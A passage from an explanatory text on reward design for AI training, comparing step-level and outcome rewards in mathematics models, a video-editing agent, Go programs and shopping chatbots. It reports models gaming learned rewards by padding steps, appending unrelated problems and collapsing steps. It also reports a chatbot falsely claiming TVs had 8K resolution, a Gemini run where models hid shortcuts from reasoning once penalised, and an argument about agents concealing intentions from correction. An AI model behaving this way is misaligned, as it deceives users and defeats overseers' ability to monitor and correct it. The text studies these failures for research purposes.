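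But crediting steps this way gives up the guarantee. Suppose the model finds a clever substitution that gives it a 0.90 chance of success, but the prover can't use it, so the prover's chance falls from 0.40 to 0.10. With α = 5, the substitution gets a credit of 0.90 − 5 × 0.30 = −0.60. A routine step that gives the model a 0.50 chance and leaves the prover's chance unchanged gets 0.50, so training favours the routine step. The prover then has the same effect as a labeller who marks down every method except their own. Setlur and colleagues try to limit this by requiring that the prover's ranking not conflict too much with the model's, but they don't know how to choose good provers automatically as the model improves.

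Errors in the network that predicts the prover's chances of success matter less in the middle of a solution, because they also cancel there if the learner adds up all the rewards. Errors at the end don't cancel, so if the developer uses the network's prediction there instead of checking the answer, the model can gain by finishing with text that the network scores too highly. Dropping the negative rewards would also be a mistake, because the model could then earn reward by making an error and correcting it, as the corridor agent did by stepping back and forth.

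### Using the lowest score instead of the sum

Developers can also keep scoring steps for correctness but combine the scores differently. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer on the human step labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. When they added up the step scores in the usual way, training collapsed almost immediately. Steps that planned an approach scored well, so the model learned to write them without going on to solve the problem.

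The researchers then replaced the sum of future scores with the lowest of them. In the committee problem, the right solution now gets 0.95 and the wrong one 0.10, and restating cannot raise either score. Models trained on these step scores were about as accurate as models trained on final answers, but needed only about 30% as many training steps. The best model, which had 7 billion parameters and was also trained with final-answer checks on a tenth of the problems, averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks.

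Summing step scores doesn't always lead to collapse. According to the project's training notes, *Logs of PURE*, it was also stable when the researchers supplied 8,000 right answers instead of 800. That model averaged 51.2%, compared with 50.9% for the lowest-score method with the same number of answers. Frequent checks of the outcome seem to have kept the model from pursuing step scores for their own sake. Training on step scores without such checks remains risky. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), for instance, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way learned to put its whole solution into one long step.

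### DeepSeek-R1 and the return to final answers

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models while developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, but abandoned them. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain that learned reward models, whether they judge steps or outcomes, are prone to reward hacking in large training runs. Retraining them takes a lot of computing power and complicates training. The researchers also found it hard to define a single step in general reasoning and to determine whether it was correct. Automatic labels might not be good enough, and people can't label steps on the scale required.

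For mathematics, a program sets one reward by comparing the model's final answer with the known one. A second reward, with the same weight, depends only on whether the model has put its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. The training algorithm, GRPO, has the model attempt each problem 16 times, then subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward and divides by the standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts are right and all 16 use the markers correctly, every step of a right attempt gets +1.73 and every step of a wrong one gets −0.58.

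With these rewards alone, a version called DeepSeek-R1-Zero went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. The starting figure helps to explain why outcome rewards were enough. If a model solves a problem 15.6% of the time, a group of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of including at least one correct answer, so the reward is not sparse in the way Enduro's score was for A3C. This is strong evidence that a capable model can learn to reason well without step rewards. It is less informative about progress rewards, because the objections about defining and labelling steps concern scorers that judge whether each step is correct.

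The final-answer reward also left the model free to write its reasoning in any form. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. For DeepSeek-R1, Guo and colleagues added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. It lowered performance slightly, but they kept it because people prefer readable reasoning. This reward added readability to the goal and wasn't meant to help the model find answers.

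### Grading whole proofs

Final answers are no use for training a model to write proofs, where the reasoning is the whole task. In November 2025, DeepSeek went back to learned judges for this purpose. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to read a complete proof, list its faults and give it a single grade: 1 for a rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound proof with small errors or gaps, and 0 for a proof with a fatal error. Because the whole proof gets one grade, the model that writes it can't get a higher reward by adding steps.

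The verifier learned from proofs that mathematicians had graded, and its reward depended on how close its grade came to theirs. It could therefore still earn reward by giving a flawed proof the right grade for invented reasons. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues trained a meta-verifier to check whether the faults the verifier listed were real and justified the grade, and they included the meta-verifier's score in the verifier's reward. The meta-verifier's average quality score for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the verifier's grades were no more accurate than before. A test of the grades alone would have missed the improvement in reasoning.

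The model that writes proofs must also grade its own work. Its reward, provided it keeps to the required format, is

0.76 × proof grade + 0.24 × quality of the self-assessment

where the quality depends on how accurate the model's own grade is and whether its criticisms hold up. A model that writes a worthless proof and admits it can earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns 0. A rigorous proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The model therefore does best by finding and repairing its own errors before it finishes.

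A fixed verifier would probably have fallen behind, as DeepSeek had warned in the case of R1. Shao and colleagues kept retraining it on new proofs that were hard to judge. To label these proofs, they ran the verifier many times on each one and used the meta-verifier to confirm the faults it reported. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

With a long search at test time, the finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It also scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs, so the results don't depend on the verifier's scores. They show that a learned judge of reasoning can serve as a reward in large-scale training, which DeepSeek had avoided for R1. The researchers didn't train a comparison model on step scores,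 so it's unclear whether grading whole proofs works better than scoring single steps.

### Mixing step and outcome rewards

Two comparisons from 2026 tested mixtures of step and outcome rewards on small models. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, on the school problems in GSM8K. Their process reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty if the model wrote more than one and a half times as many steps. They measured accuracy on 1,319 problems, and examined the reasoning on 45 of them:

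| Reward | Right answers | Valid reasoning | Difference in length from the reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 53.75% | 40% | 3.6 steps |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.30% | – | – |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.40% | – | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.10% | 60% | 3.5 steps |
| Process only | 63.73% | 22% | 6.5 steps |

The process reward alone raised accuracy by 10 percentage points over the outcome reward but made the reasoning worse. It led to fewer valid steps and solution lengths further from the reference, contrary to the paper's abstract. Only the mixture with 90% process reward improved both accuracy and reasoning. The differences in reasoning are uncertain because there were only 45 problems and one reported figure for each condition, though the gap between 10 and 27 valid solutions is large.

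The way the program calculates the process reward may explain the long solutions. Suppose the reference solution has four steps and the model writes four, two of which match, for a reward of 0.50. If the program counts repeats, writing the two matching steps again raises the reward to 0.67 (four out of six), and the solution is still too short for the length penalty to apply. Palandye and colleagues found that models trained on the process reward sometimes duplicated steps.

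The comparison also partly mixes steps with outcomes, because the process reward covers the last calculation in the reference solution, which usually produces the answer. The program recognises only the reference's calculations, so a model that reaches the answer by another valid method may receive no reward for its steps. This reward measures agreement with one person's method, and it may have helped mainly because a very small model benefits from a method to copy.

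In *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) used a learned scorer instead of reference solutions. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model on the hardest problems in MATH, using a version of GRPO. They were concerned that a fluent solution can earn high step scores and still be wrong, so they subtracted the average step score of the wrong attempts at each problem from the score of every wrong attempt. Right attempts kept their full scores. In one example, a well-written but wrong solution scored 0.736 and the average for wrong attempts was 0.643, so its bonus shrank to 0.093.

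This adjustment, which the researchers call centring, made the difference between success and failure on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems:

| Training reward | Attempts per problem | Right answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome only | 16 | 69.7% |
| Outcome only | 8 | 68.4% |
| Outcome and step scores, no centring | 8 | 67.8% |
| Outcome and step scores, wrong attempts centred | 8 | 74.9% |
| Outcome and step scores, wrong attempts centred | 4 | 74.1% |
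| Outcome and step scores, all attempts centred together | 4 | 63.8% |
| A separate reward for each step | 4 | 65.7% |

Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that centring only reduces noise and leaves the average update unchanged. But subtracting an amount from wrong attempts alone also widens the gap between right and wrong ones, which pushes the model harder towards right answers. Their results fit this explanation better. Subtracting a common average from all attempts would reduce noise without favouring right answers, and it gave the lowest accuracy in the table. Some of the gain may therefore come from a stronger outcome reward. The step scores have a more distinctive role when all attempts at a problem fail. The model then can't learn anything from the outcome, but the centred scores still favour attempts with better steps.

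The results were less consistent for a model with 7 billion parameters. On MATH-500, it scored 81.5% with centred step scores, compared with 77.3% for a model trained on outcomes alone. On problems from AMC 2023, another American competition, the outcome-only model scored higher, with 66.0% against 57.0%. All these tests graded only final answers, so they do not show whether the step scores made the reasoning sounder.

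## A video-editing agent that overused rewarded habits

In the mathematics experiments, a program could check the final answer, but the quality of an edited video is partly a matter of taste. A video-editing agent may also work through dozens of turns before it produces a result. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained such an agent with and without a score for every turn. The scores encouraged habits that seemed useful early in training, but the agent later overused those habits and often ran out of time before finishing an edit.

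### Four stages of cutting a trailer

Zhao and colleagues built 797 tasks from 49 films and their released trailers. They used 716 tasks for training and 81, from six other films, for testing. Each task covers one stage in the editing of a short stretch of trailer:

| Task | What the agent does | Test tasks | Average turns before training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content Selection | picks the right shots from a pool of 21 to 36 | 14 | 22 |
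| Narrative Sequencing | puts shuffled shots in order | 15 | 15 |
| Rough Cut | chooses where each shot starts and ends | 26 | 22 |
| Fine Cut | adds dialogue, music and transitions, and renders the video | 26 | 87 |

The agent was Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model. It could look at still frames, but it received sound only as measurements, descriptions and transcripts. Each attempt lasted at most 100 turns, where a turn is one request to the model, which may then use several tools. A missing or invalid file scored 0.

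The outcome score runs from 0 to 1. For the first two tasks, a program compares the agent's answer with the released trailer. Rough Cut combines a program's score with the judgement of a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Fine Cut relies on that model's judgement alone.

### What the judge rewarded

A different model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, judged each turn three times, and the researchers averaged its scores:

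- **+1:** the turn produced relevant new information, a verified correction or an edit that clearly advanced the task.
- **0:** the turn was routine, such as a file operation or a check that found nothing new.
- **−1:** the turn contained an error, a false claim to have checked something, or persistent repetition.

The rule against repetition applied only if the agent ran the same command and got the same output three turns in a row, so the agent could keep looking at slightly different frames without breaking it.

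The researchers trained the agent with GRPO, using eight attempts at each task. Every turn in an attempt received the same credit for the outcome. The researchers then added process credit, with a weight λ of 0.5, by comparing each turn's score with the scores at the same turn number in the other attempts.

Suppose that at turn 30, six attempts examine new footage and score +1, while two write their answer file, which the judge considers routine and scores 0. The average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.46. After weighting, examining footage gets +0.27 credit and writing the answer gets −0.81. The outcome can outweigh this if the attempts that finish score much better than the rest. But as long as every attempt still finishes in time, the outcome gives the agent little reason to stop examining footage.

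Zhao and colleagues say the process scores encouraged visual inspection, reasoning and reflection. The judge received the agent's actions and their results but not its reasoning, so it could reward reasoning and reflection only through the actions they led to.

### More looking, fewer finished edits

With the weight fixed at 0.5, the process reward kept rising over the 50 training updates, but the outcome reward fell after update 30. Like the frozen reward models in Atari, the judge did not change during training, so it could not adapt when the agent began to exploit it.

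The researchers also trained one agent on outcomes alone and another with a process weight that faded to zero. They ran each finished agent four times on every test task:

| Behaviour in testing | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Faded weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turns per attempt | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Images viewed per attempt | 84.2 | 143.6 | 129.8 |
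| Attempts that ran out of budget | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters of reasoning per turn | 618 | 761 | 1,035 |
| Turns with a phrase suggesting reflection | 19.0% | 24.8% | 36.0% |

The fixed-weight agent kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a result. In Content Selection, it averaged 70 turns, compared with 35 for the outcome-only agent. It scored 0.482, below the untrained model's 0.657 and almost the same as the 0.478 it would have got by selecting every shot in the pool.

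The figures for reflection are harder to interpret because they count phrases such as "wait" and "let me recheck", which don't show that the agent found or corrected a mistake. The agent with the faded weight also reasoned and reflected most, although the judge didn't influence its last 20 or so training updates. Time spent on these habits therefore isn't always wasted. The habits did harm when the agent stopped finishing its work.

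### Fading the guidance out

The agent with the faded weight started from a copy of the fixed-weight agent at update 20. Over the next ten updates, the weight followed the formula

λ = 0.5 × (1 − (u − 20)/10)³

where u is the number of the update. The weight was 0.36 at update 21, 0.06 at update 25 and 0 from update 30 onwards. From then on, the outcome alone determined which behaviour earned the most reward. The judge's earlier scores could still affect where the agent started from, much as a potential acts as an initial estimate.

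| Test score | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed weight | Faded weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | about 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

On the first three task types, training with the faded weight averaged 0.568 and outcome-only training averaged 0.559. This difference of 0.009 is too small to favour either method. Training with the faded weight scored 0.052 higher on Narrative Sequencing and slightly lower on the other two types. There were only 15 sequencing tasks, so a rise of 0.78 on one of them would account for that whole gain.

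The difference is larger in Fine Cut, where training with the faded weight improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 for outcome-only training. With 26 tasks and a maximum score of 1, at least three tasks must have improved to produce a gap that large. But the researchers trained each agent only once and reported no error bars. Running the tests four times averages out luck in the agent's attempts, but not in training. A Gemini model also gave all the Fine Cut scores, so the agent may have learned to produce edits that both Gemini judges tend to score highly.

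The evidence that fading prevented the collapse is stronger. The fixed and faded runs shared their first 20 updates, but about 143 of 324 attempts ran out of budget in the fixed run, compared with 20 of 324 in the faded run. However, the researchers chose when to fade the weight after seeing the fixed-weight run go wrong, and a developer with a new task wouldn't know the right moment in advance. They also didn't test a smaller constant weight, which might have worked as well. Fading may come too late if an agent already leaves nearly every attempt unfinished, because the outcome then gives it little to learn from.

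Zhao and colleagues suggest that process scores helped most in Fine Cut because its attempts mix good and bad turns, which an outcome reward can't separate. Before training, the judge rated 17% of Fine Cut turns positive and 36% negative. In the other tasks, 43 to 55% were positive and 9 to 12% negative. The explanation is plausible, but it rests on four task types and on ratings by the same judge that supplied the process scores.

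### Three exploits and the formulas behind them

The video agent's habits were at least related to its task. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) found cruder exploits when they trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on the judgements of another language model. The judge marked each step of a solution as correct or incorrect, then scored the whole solution 1 or 0. It had learned from a language model's repeated checks of solutions, without access to the right answers. The researchers tried several ways of turning its judgements into a reward, and the mathematics model developed three exploits.

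The simplest reward was the verdict on the model's entire text, with no requirement that the verdict concern the original problem. The model learned to attempt the assigned problem and then add an unrelated one that it could solve. In one case, it had to work out how many minutes a walk takes and answered 2.5 instead of 204. It then correctly multiplied a small matrix by −½ and got the full reward of 1. Training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps, while accuracy on test problems fell almost to zero.

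**Multiplying steps.** Another reward gave credit for the share of correct steps:

reward = 0.4 × (correct steps / all steps) + 0.6 × verdict

Dividing by the number of steps makes each mistake count for less in a longer solution, so it can reward the padding it ought to discourage. A failed solution with one wrong step out of five gets 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.32. If the model splits the correct work into 19 steps, the same solution gets 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.38. When all attempts at a problem fail, their rewards differ only by these small amounts, and GRPO magnifies the differences. A problem that took the model 19 steps early in training took 39 steps later, with simple conversions spread over several lines. Progress rewards cancel over a solution, so they would not have rewarded the extra lines.

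A rule called selective advantage also encouraged padding. It credits only the correct steps of an accepted solution and penalizes only the incorrect steps of a rejected one. The judge missed many errors in long solutions, so a long rejected solution received little penalty.

**Collapsing to one step.** A third method, taken from earlier work, gives each correct step a reward of 1/K in a solution of K steps, and each incorrect step −1/K. It subtracts the average over all steps in all attempts, divides by the standard deviation, and credits each step with its own result plus those of the steps after it. Take two correct solutions, one written as a single step and the other as ten. Their steps earn 1 and 0.1 each, and the average over all 11 steps is 0.18. Every step of the longer solution is therefore below average, and these shortfalls add up:

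| Correct solution | Reward per step | Credit for the first step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One step | 1.0 | +3.2 |
| Ten steps | 0.1 | −3.2 |

Both solutions are entirely correct, but training favours the one-step version, so the model learned to put its whole solution inside a single pair of step markers.

### Rules about form

Rahman and colleagues stopped the first exploit by rewarding a solution only if it had exactly one marked answer and nothing after it. With these rules, a model trained using a judge that wrote out its reasons before its verdict averaged 47.4% on six mathematics tests. A model trained using the known correct answers averaged 43.9%. The judge-trained model scored higher on all six tests, though by only one problem on each of the two AIME sets.

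This is another case in which a learned reward trained a better model than the true reward did. The model received only a verdict on each whole solution, so credit for individual steps does not explain why it did better. The judge may have helped by rejecting correct answers reached through faulty reasoning, but the experiment does not isolate the cause.

The same rules did not stop the padding, because a solution of 39 tiny steps can still have one answer and nothing after it. The researchers also had to penalize the number of steps for the methods that scored steps separately. On three of the tests, selective advantage did best, with 44.0%, compared with 41.1% for the verdict alone and 38.0% for known answers. The formula based on the share of correct steps did worst among the methods that used the judge's scores. Rules about form work against exploits that a developer has already seen,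 but the model can still find others.

### Using step scores only when every attempt fails

*VeriGate* describes a more general safeguard for tasks in which a program can check the result. If some attempts at a problem are right and others wrong, the model trains on the final-answer check alone. Scores for individual steps count only when every attempt is wrong, which is common. Before training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH problems, and after one pass through the training data it still failed every attempt on 39.9%.

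This gate fades out the guidance problem by problem. Once the model finds a right answer to a problem, the step scores stop affecting that problem's updates, and nobody has to choose a date in advance. The researchers tested the gate with two kinds of step reward on the small model:

| Training reward | MATH-500 | AMC |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final-answer check only | 39.8% | 15.1% |
| Product of step scores, no gate | 14.2% | 3.6% |
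| Product of step scores, with gate | 39.6% | 25.3% |
| Credit for each step, no gate | 34.0% | 7.2% |
| Credit for each step, with gate | 41.6% | 27.7% |

The gate prevented most of the damage from both kinds of step reward. The evidence that gated step scores beat a final-answer check is weaker. Much of the gain came from the AMC competition problems, and another version of GRPO without step scores reached 44.4% on MATH-500. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the gate and step credit raised the MATH-500 score only from 61.7% to 62.3%.

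On problems the model always fails, the gate also doesn't prevent a padded attempt from earning more than a short one, because each step's credit includes the scores of all later steps. A proof in *VeriGate* rules out gains from changes that shift or rescale every score for a problem equally, but padding one attempt is not such a change. On a set of especially hard problems, the gated model got a higher score from an independent scorer (0.142) than a model trained on the product of step scores did (0.033), but both models were right less than 2% of the time.

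A gate of this kind could even have harmed the video agent. If all eight attempts had run out of turns and scored 0, the gate would have given control to the judge that had encouraged the extra looking.

### A penalty on written reasoning

Feedback on a model's process can also change what it reports without improving what it does. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), gives the details of this small run, which was not part of any production model. Language about shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from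 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that penalising the reasoning made the model mention them less. Google gives this result as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

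## Go programs with and without human examples

The video-editing agent did best when its judge's guidance faded out partway through training. The benefits and drawbacks of human guidance are easier to see in the board game Go, because the rules settle who wins. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 points, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. DeepMind's program AlphaGo learned first from games between people. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, trained without human games and became much stronger.

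People gave AlphaGo examples to imitate rather than feedback on its moves. But a learner can find out what people consider good play from either examples or feedback, so comparing Go programs trained with and without human examples can show how much that information helps.

### Imitating people, then learning to win

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) trained AlphaGo in stages. A network first learned to predict human moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. In positions it had not seen, it picked the human's move 57% of the time. A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end. The copy went on to win more than 80% of its games against the network that only imitated people. Another network learned from the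 self-play games to estimate who was winning.

To choose a move, AlphaGo searched through possible continuations. It favoured moves that had led to good positions so far, and added a bonus proportional to

P / (1 + N)

where P is the probability that a network gives the move and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. A move with a P of 0.2 therefore starts with a bonus 200 times as large as a move with a P of 0.001. The search can still reach the second move, but it looks there much later.

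AlphaGo took P, the prior probability of each move, from the network that imitated people. This worked better than taking it from the stronger self-play network. Silver and colleagues presumed this was because people choose a varied set of promising moves, while a network trained to win concentrates on one. Self-play was the better source for estimating who was winning. Human examples helped direct the search to promising moves, but they also steered it away from moves that people rarely play.

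This first version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none in 2015. In 2016, a later version, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles.

### Starting from random moves

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, removed the human games. AlphaGo Zero starts by playing at random. Its single network gives a probability for each move and an estimate v, between −1 and 1, of who will win. Training repeats four steps:

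1. In each position of a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how play might continue, guided by the network.
2. It chooses a move according to how often the search tried each one.
3. At the end of the game, the rules give each side its result, +1 or −1.
4. The network adjusts its move probabilities towards the search's choices, and v towards the result.

The search usually finds better moves than the network would alone, so the network has a slightly stronger player to learn from. The search also improves as the network improves.

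The reward in Go is sparse because it comes only at the end of a long game, but self-play makes it usable. Every game has a winner, so even random play produces wins to learn from, unlike random driving in Enduro.

The estimate v is a guess about what will follow, much like the one people seem to make when they compare clips of an agent. But training keeps correcting v against the results of finished games, and the program gets no reward for reaching a position with a high v.

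### Predicting experts and beating them

To measure what learning from people contributes, the researchers trained a second network of the same design on human games. They tested both networks on games between professionals and used each network to guide a player that used search.

| | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training time | 3 days | 3 days |
| Professionals' moves predicted | 54.3% | 49.0% |
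| Error in predicting who won | 0.207 | 0.177 |
| Playing strength | stronger at first | stronger within 24 hours |

A network that gave both players even odds in every game would have an error of 0.25. The researchers write that the human-trained network was better at predicting winners, but their figures show that it was worse at this and better only at predicting moves.

After 36 hours of training, the self-play program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, which took several months to train. After 72 hours, it beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0.

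The human-trained network had learned from amateurs, so its weakness doesn't show that professional knowledge is a handicap. A better comparison is with AlphaGo Master, which used AlphaGo Zero's learning method but started by imitating human games. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. Even this match doesn't isolate the effect of starting from human games, because Master also used hand-written descriptions of the board and fast simulated games, which AlphaGo Zero did not use.

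AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, but ended up preferring variations that nobody had known. Its larger network still matched professionals' moves 51.3% of the time, slightly more often than the smaller one. It was slow to learn ladders, long capturing sequences that are among the first things a human beginner learns.

Silver and colleagues conclude that training without human games takes "just a few more hours." The extra training was practical because a computer can play many games at once. At 0.4 seconds a move and about 150 moves a game, the 4.9 million games of the three-day run would take about nine years if played one after another. If each attempt needed a patient or a real robot, starting from human examples would be far more valuable.

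Feedback probably follows the same pattern, in which human guidance speeds up the start but can hold the learner back if it stays in force. The human-trained network's goal was to match people's moves, so any better move counted as an error. AlphaGo's second stage replaced that goal with winning. The automatic labels in Breakout were never replaced in this way, and they favoured an expert who had not discovered the tunnel.

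### The argument against judging in advance

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, a leader of the AlphaGo project, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, extend this argument to AI in general. They object to what they call human prejudgement, in which an expert judges an agent's action without seeing what it leads to. They argue that this puts an "impenetrable ceiling" on the agent, because it can't discover strategies that the expert fails to appreciate.

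Silver and Sutton instead propose rewards based on measured consequences. A health assistant could earn reward from its user's resting heart rate and sleep, and a language tutor from exam results. Both have since cofounded companies to build agents that learn from experience. Sutton's is Oak Lab, and Silver's is Ineffable Intelligence, which is worth $5 billion according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026).

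Silver and Sutton also remark that training on human feedback made value functions unnecessary, because human experts replaced machine-estimated values. This is a problem because no result ever corrects an expert's estimate when it serves as the reward. AlphaGo Zero's value estimates were poor at first, but the results of its games corrected them.

A model trained on human judgments can improve only as far as the judges can recognise good work, which may be far above what they can do themselves. DeepSeek's proof-writing model outscored every human in a Putnam competition, although its verifier was first trained on mathematicians' grades. Checking a proof is easier than finding one, and a correct proof contains everything the judge needs. A plan for a new medical treatment doesn't, so if the treatment works for reasons nobody understands yet, an expert who reads the plan will mark it down,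 and training will discourage the model from proposing it.

Evidence from language models supports part of the argument. Silver and Sutton cite AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs, mostly by human mathematicians, and generated 100 million more by trial and error with a program that checks proofs. They say it learned to prove theorems quite differently from people. DeepSeek-R1, which had further training under human supervision, scored 79.8% in mathematics, according to a press release from Nature Asia. That is only about two percentage points more than DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

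So outcome rewards can replace a good deal of human instruction. But R1-Zero began as a language model that had already learned from human writing, which makes it more like AlphaGo than AlphaGo Zero. The strategies it developed were also familiar, such as checking its own work, the example given in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The new corner sequences in Go remain better evidence that outcome training can find methods experts had overlooked.

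### Tasks that no rule can score

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but its designers gave it the exact rules of Go, including a way to score any finished game. Few tasks come with anything similar. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models*, rewards in DeepSeek's work are better suited to mathematics and code, where a program can verify the answer, than to questions about what people like to read.

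Silver and Sutton concede that agents trained in simulators never moved from problems with one precisely defined reward to a world with many vague ones. They propose a network that turns the user's goal into a reward by choosing and combining measurements. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The combination then changes over time based on the user's satisfaction.

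This lets human judgement define the goal again, while the measurements guide the agent between judgements. In Enduro the roles were reversed, as people guided the agent and the game's score defined the goal. Delay also remains a problem, because a fitness programme takes months to show results, whereas AlphaGo Zero finished a game in about a minute.

### Measurements that miss the goal

A measured outcome can represent the goal as poorly as a careless judgement. In NetHack, a program meant to reward agents for finding the Oracle checked for a symbol on the screen, and agents got the reward through in-game hallucination.

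In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes (2025) accepts that agents trained on experience could become extremely capable, and thinks this makes the choice of reward more dangerous. An agent that maximised its user's fitness measurements might do best by forcing the user to exercise without end. Letting the user's feedback reweight a hundred such measurements doesn't help if every weighting rewards something harmful. And if the feedback itself becomes the goal, the agent can gain by pressuring or manipulating the person who gives it.

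Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a bad reward by trial and error, as people do when they notice someone gaming a target, but admit there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Byrnes replies that trial and error works for today's agents but would fail with an agent that could foresee the correction and hide its intentions until correction was impossible.

The game experiments are consistent with both positions. Continued labelling fixed most exploits in Atari, and the NetHack researchers stopped the hallucination trick by changing the task. But none of those agents could anticipate these fixes, so their failure to resist them is weak evidence about more capable systems. Some safety researchers would deliberately keep the ceiling, because people can't check a strategy they don't understand.

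### Judging after the consequences

People can also judge an outcome after it happens, and Silver and Sutton accept this kind of feedback. For example, a user who reports whether a cake tasted good is measuring a consequence, whereas an expert who approves the recipe is predicting how the cake will taste.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested the difference with chatbots that advise shoppers. The customer has a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but can't see the products' features and has to ask. A rating at the end of the conversation depends partly on what the customer expects from the purchase, and chatbots trained on such ratings learned to inflate that expectation. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

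The alternative is to simulate the purchase, reveal whether the product meets the requirement and only then ask for a rating. The chatbot's claims don't change the product's features, so a false claim no longer earns a better rating. After this training, the chatbot in the same example said truthfully that no option had 8K resolution.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other. The usefulness score is −1 for a product that doesn't meet the requirement and 0 for buying nothing. A suitable product scores up to 1, depending on how close its price is to that of the cheapest suitable one.

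| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, measured by returns | 64% | 23% |

People rated the two chatbots almost equally before they knew the outcome, so their immediate ratings didn't show which one was misleading them. This is strong evidence that the timing of a judgement matters. However, a language model playing the customer provided the training labels, and people only tested the finished chatbots. The task also favoured this result, because the fact revealed afterwards largely determined the usefulness score.

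In principle, people who judge a move after seeing its outcome are no longer limited by their ability to predict it. A Go master who would have rejected a strange opening can see that it won. Simulated outcomes may not remove this limit as fully. Checking whether a television has 8K resolution only requires its specifications, but a simulator would have to predict the result of a new recipe or treatment. A simulator trained on what people have written may undervalue the same methods they do.

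## Training on an evaluator's approval of each step

Silver and Sutton object that experts' judgements limit what an agent can achieve, but some safety researchers want this limit. An agent that learns only plans its evaluator understands has little reason to learn a harmful plan that the evaluator would overlook. It will also miss good plans that the evaluator doesn't recognise, and researchers disagree about how serious a loss that would be.

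### Supervising the process

In 2022, Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought proposed building AI systems from small tasks that people can understand, and judging each part on its own work instead of the system's final results. They were thinking of long-range problems, such as government policy, where results arrive too late to train on. They also expected capable systems to game any measure of results. But they conceded that training a whole system on its results almost always improves the measured score, which gives developers a reason to abandon the understandable parts.

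In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes (2023) illustrates the idea with an AI system that has to find a way to make cheaper lidar, a laser sensor for cars. The system alternates between thinking and writing down a step, such as listing the existing designs and the cost of their parts. His first objection was that nobody sees the thinking behind each written step, so a sensible list of steps doesn't rule out a hidden plan.

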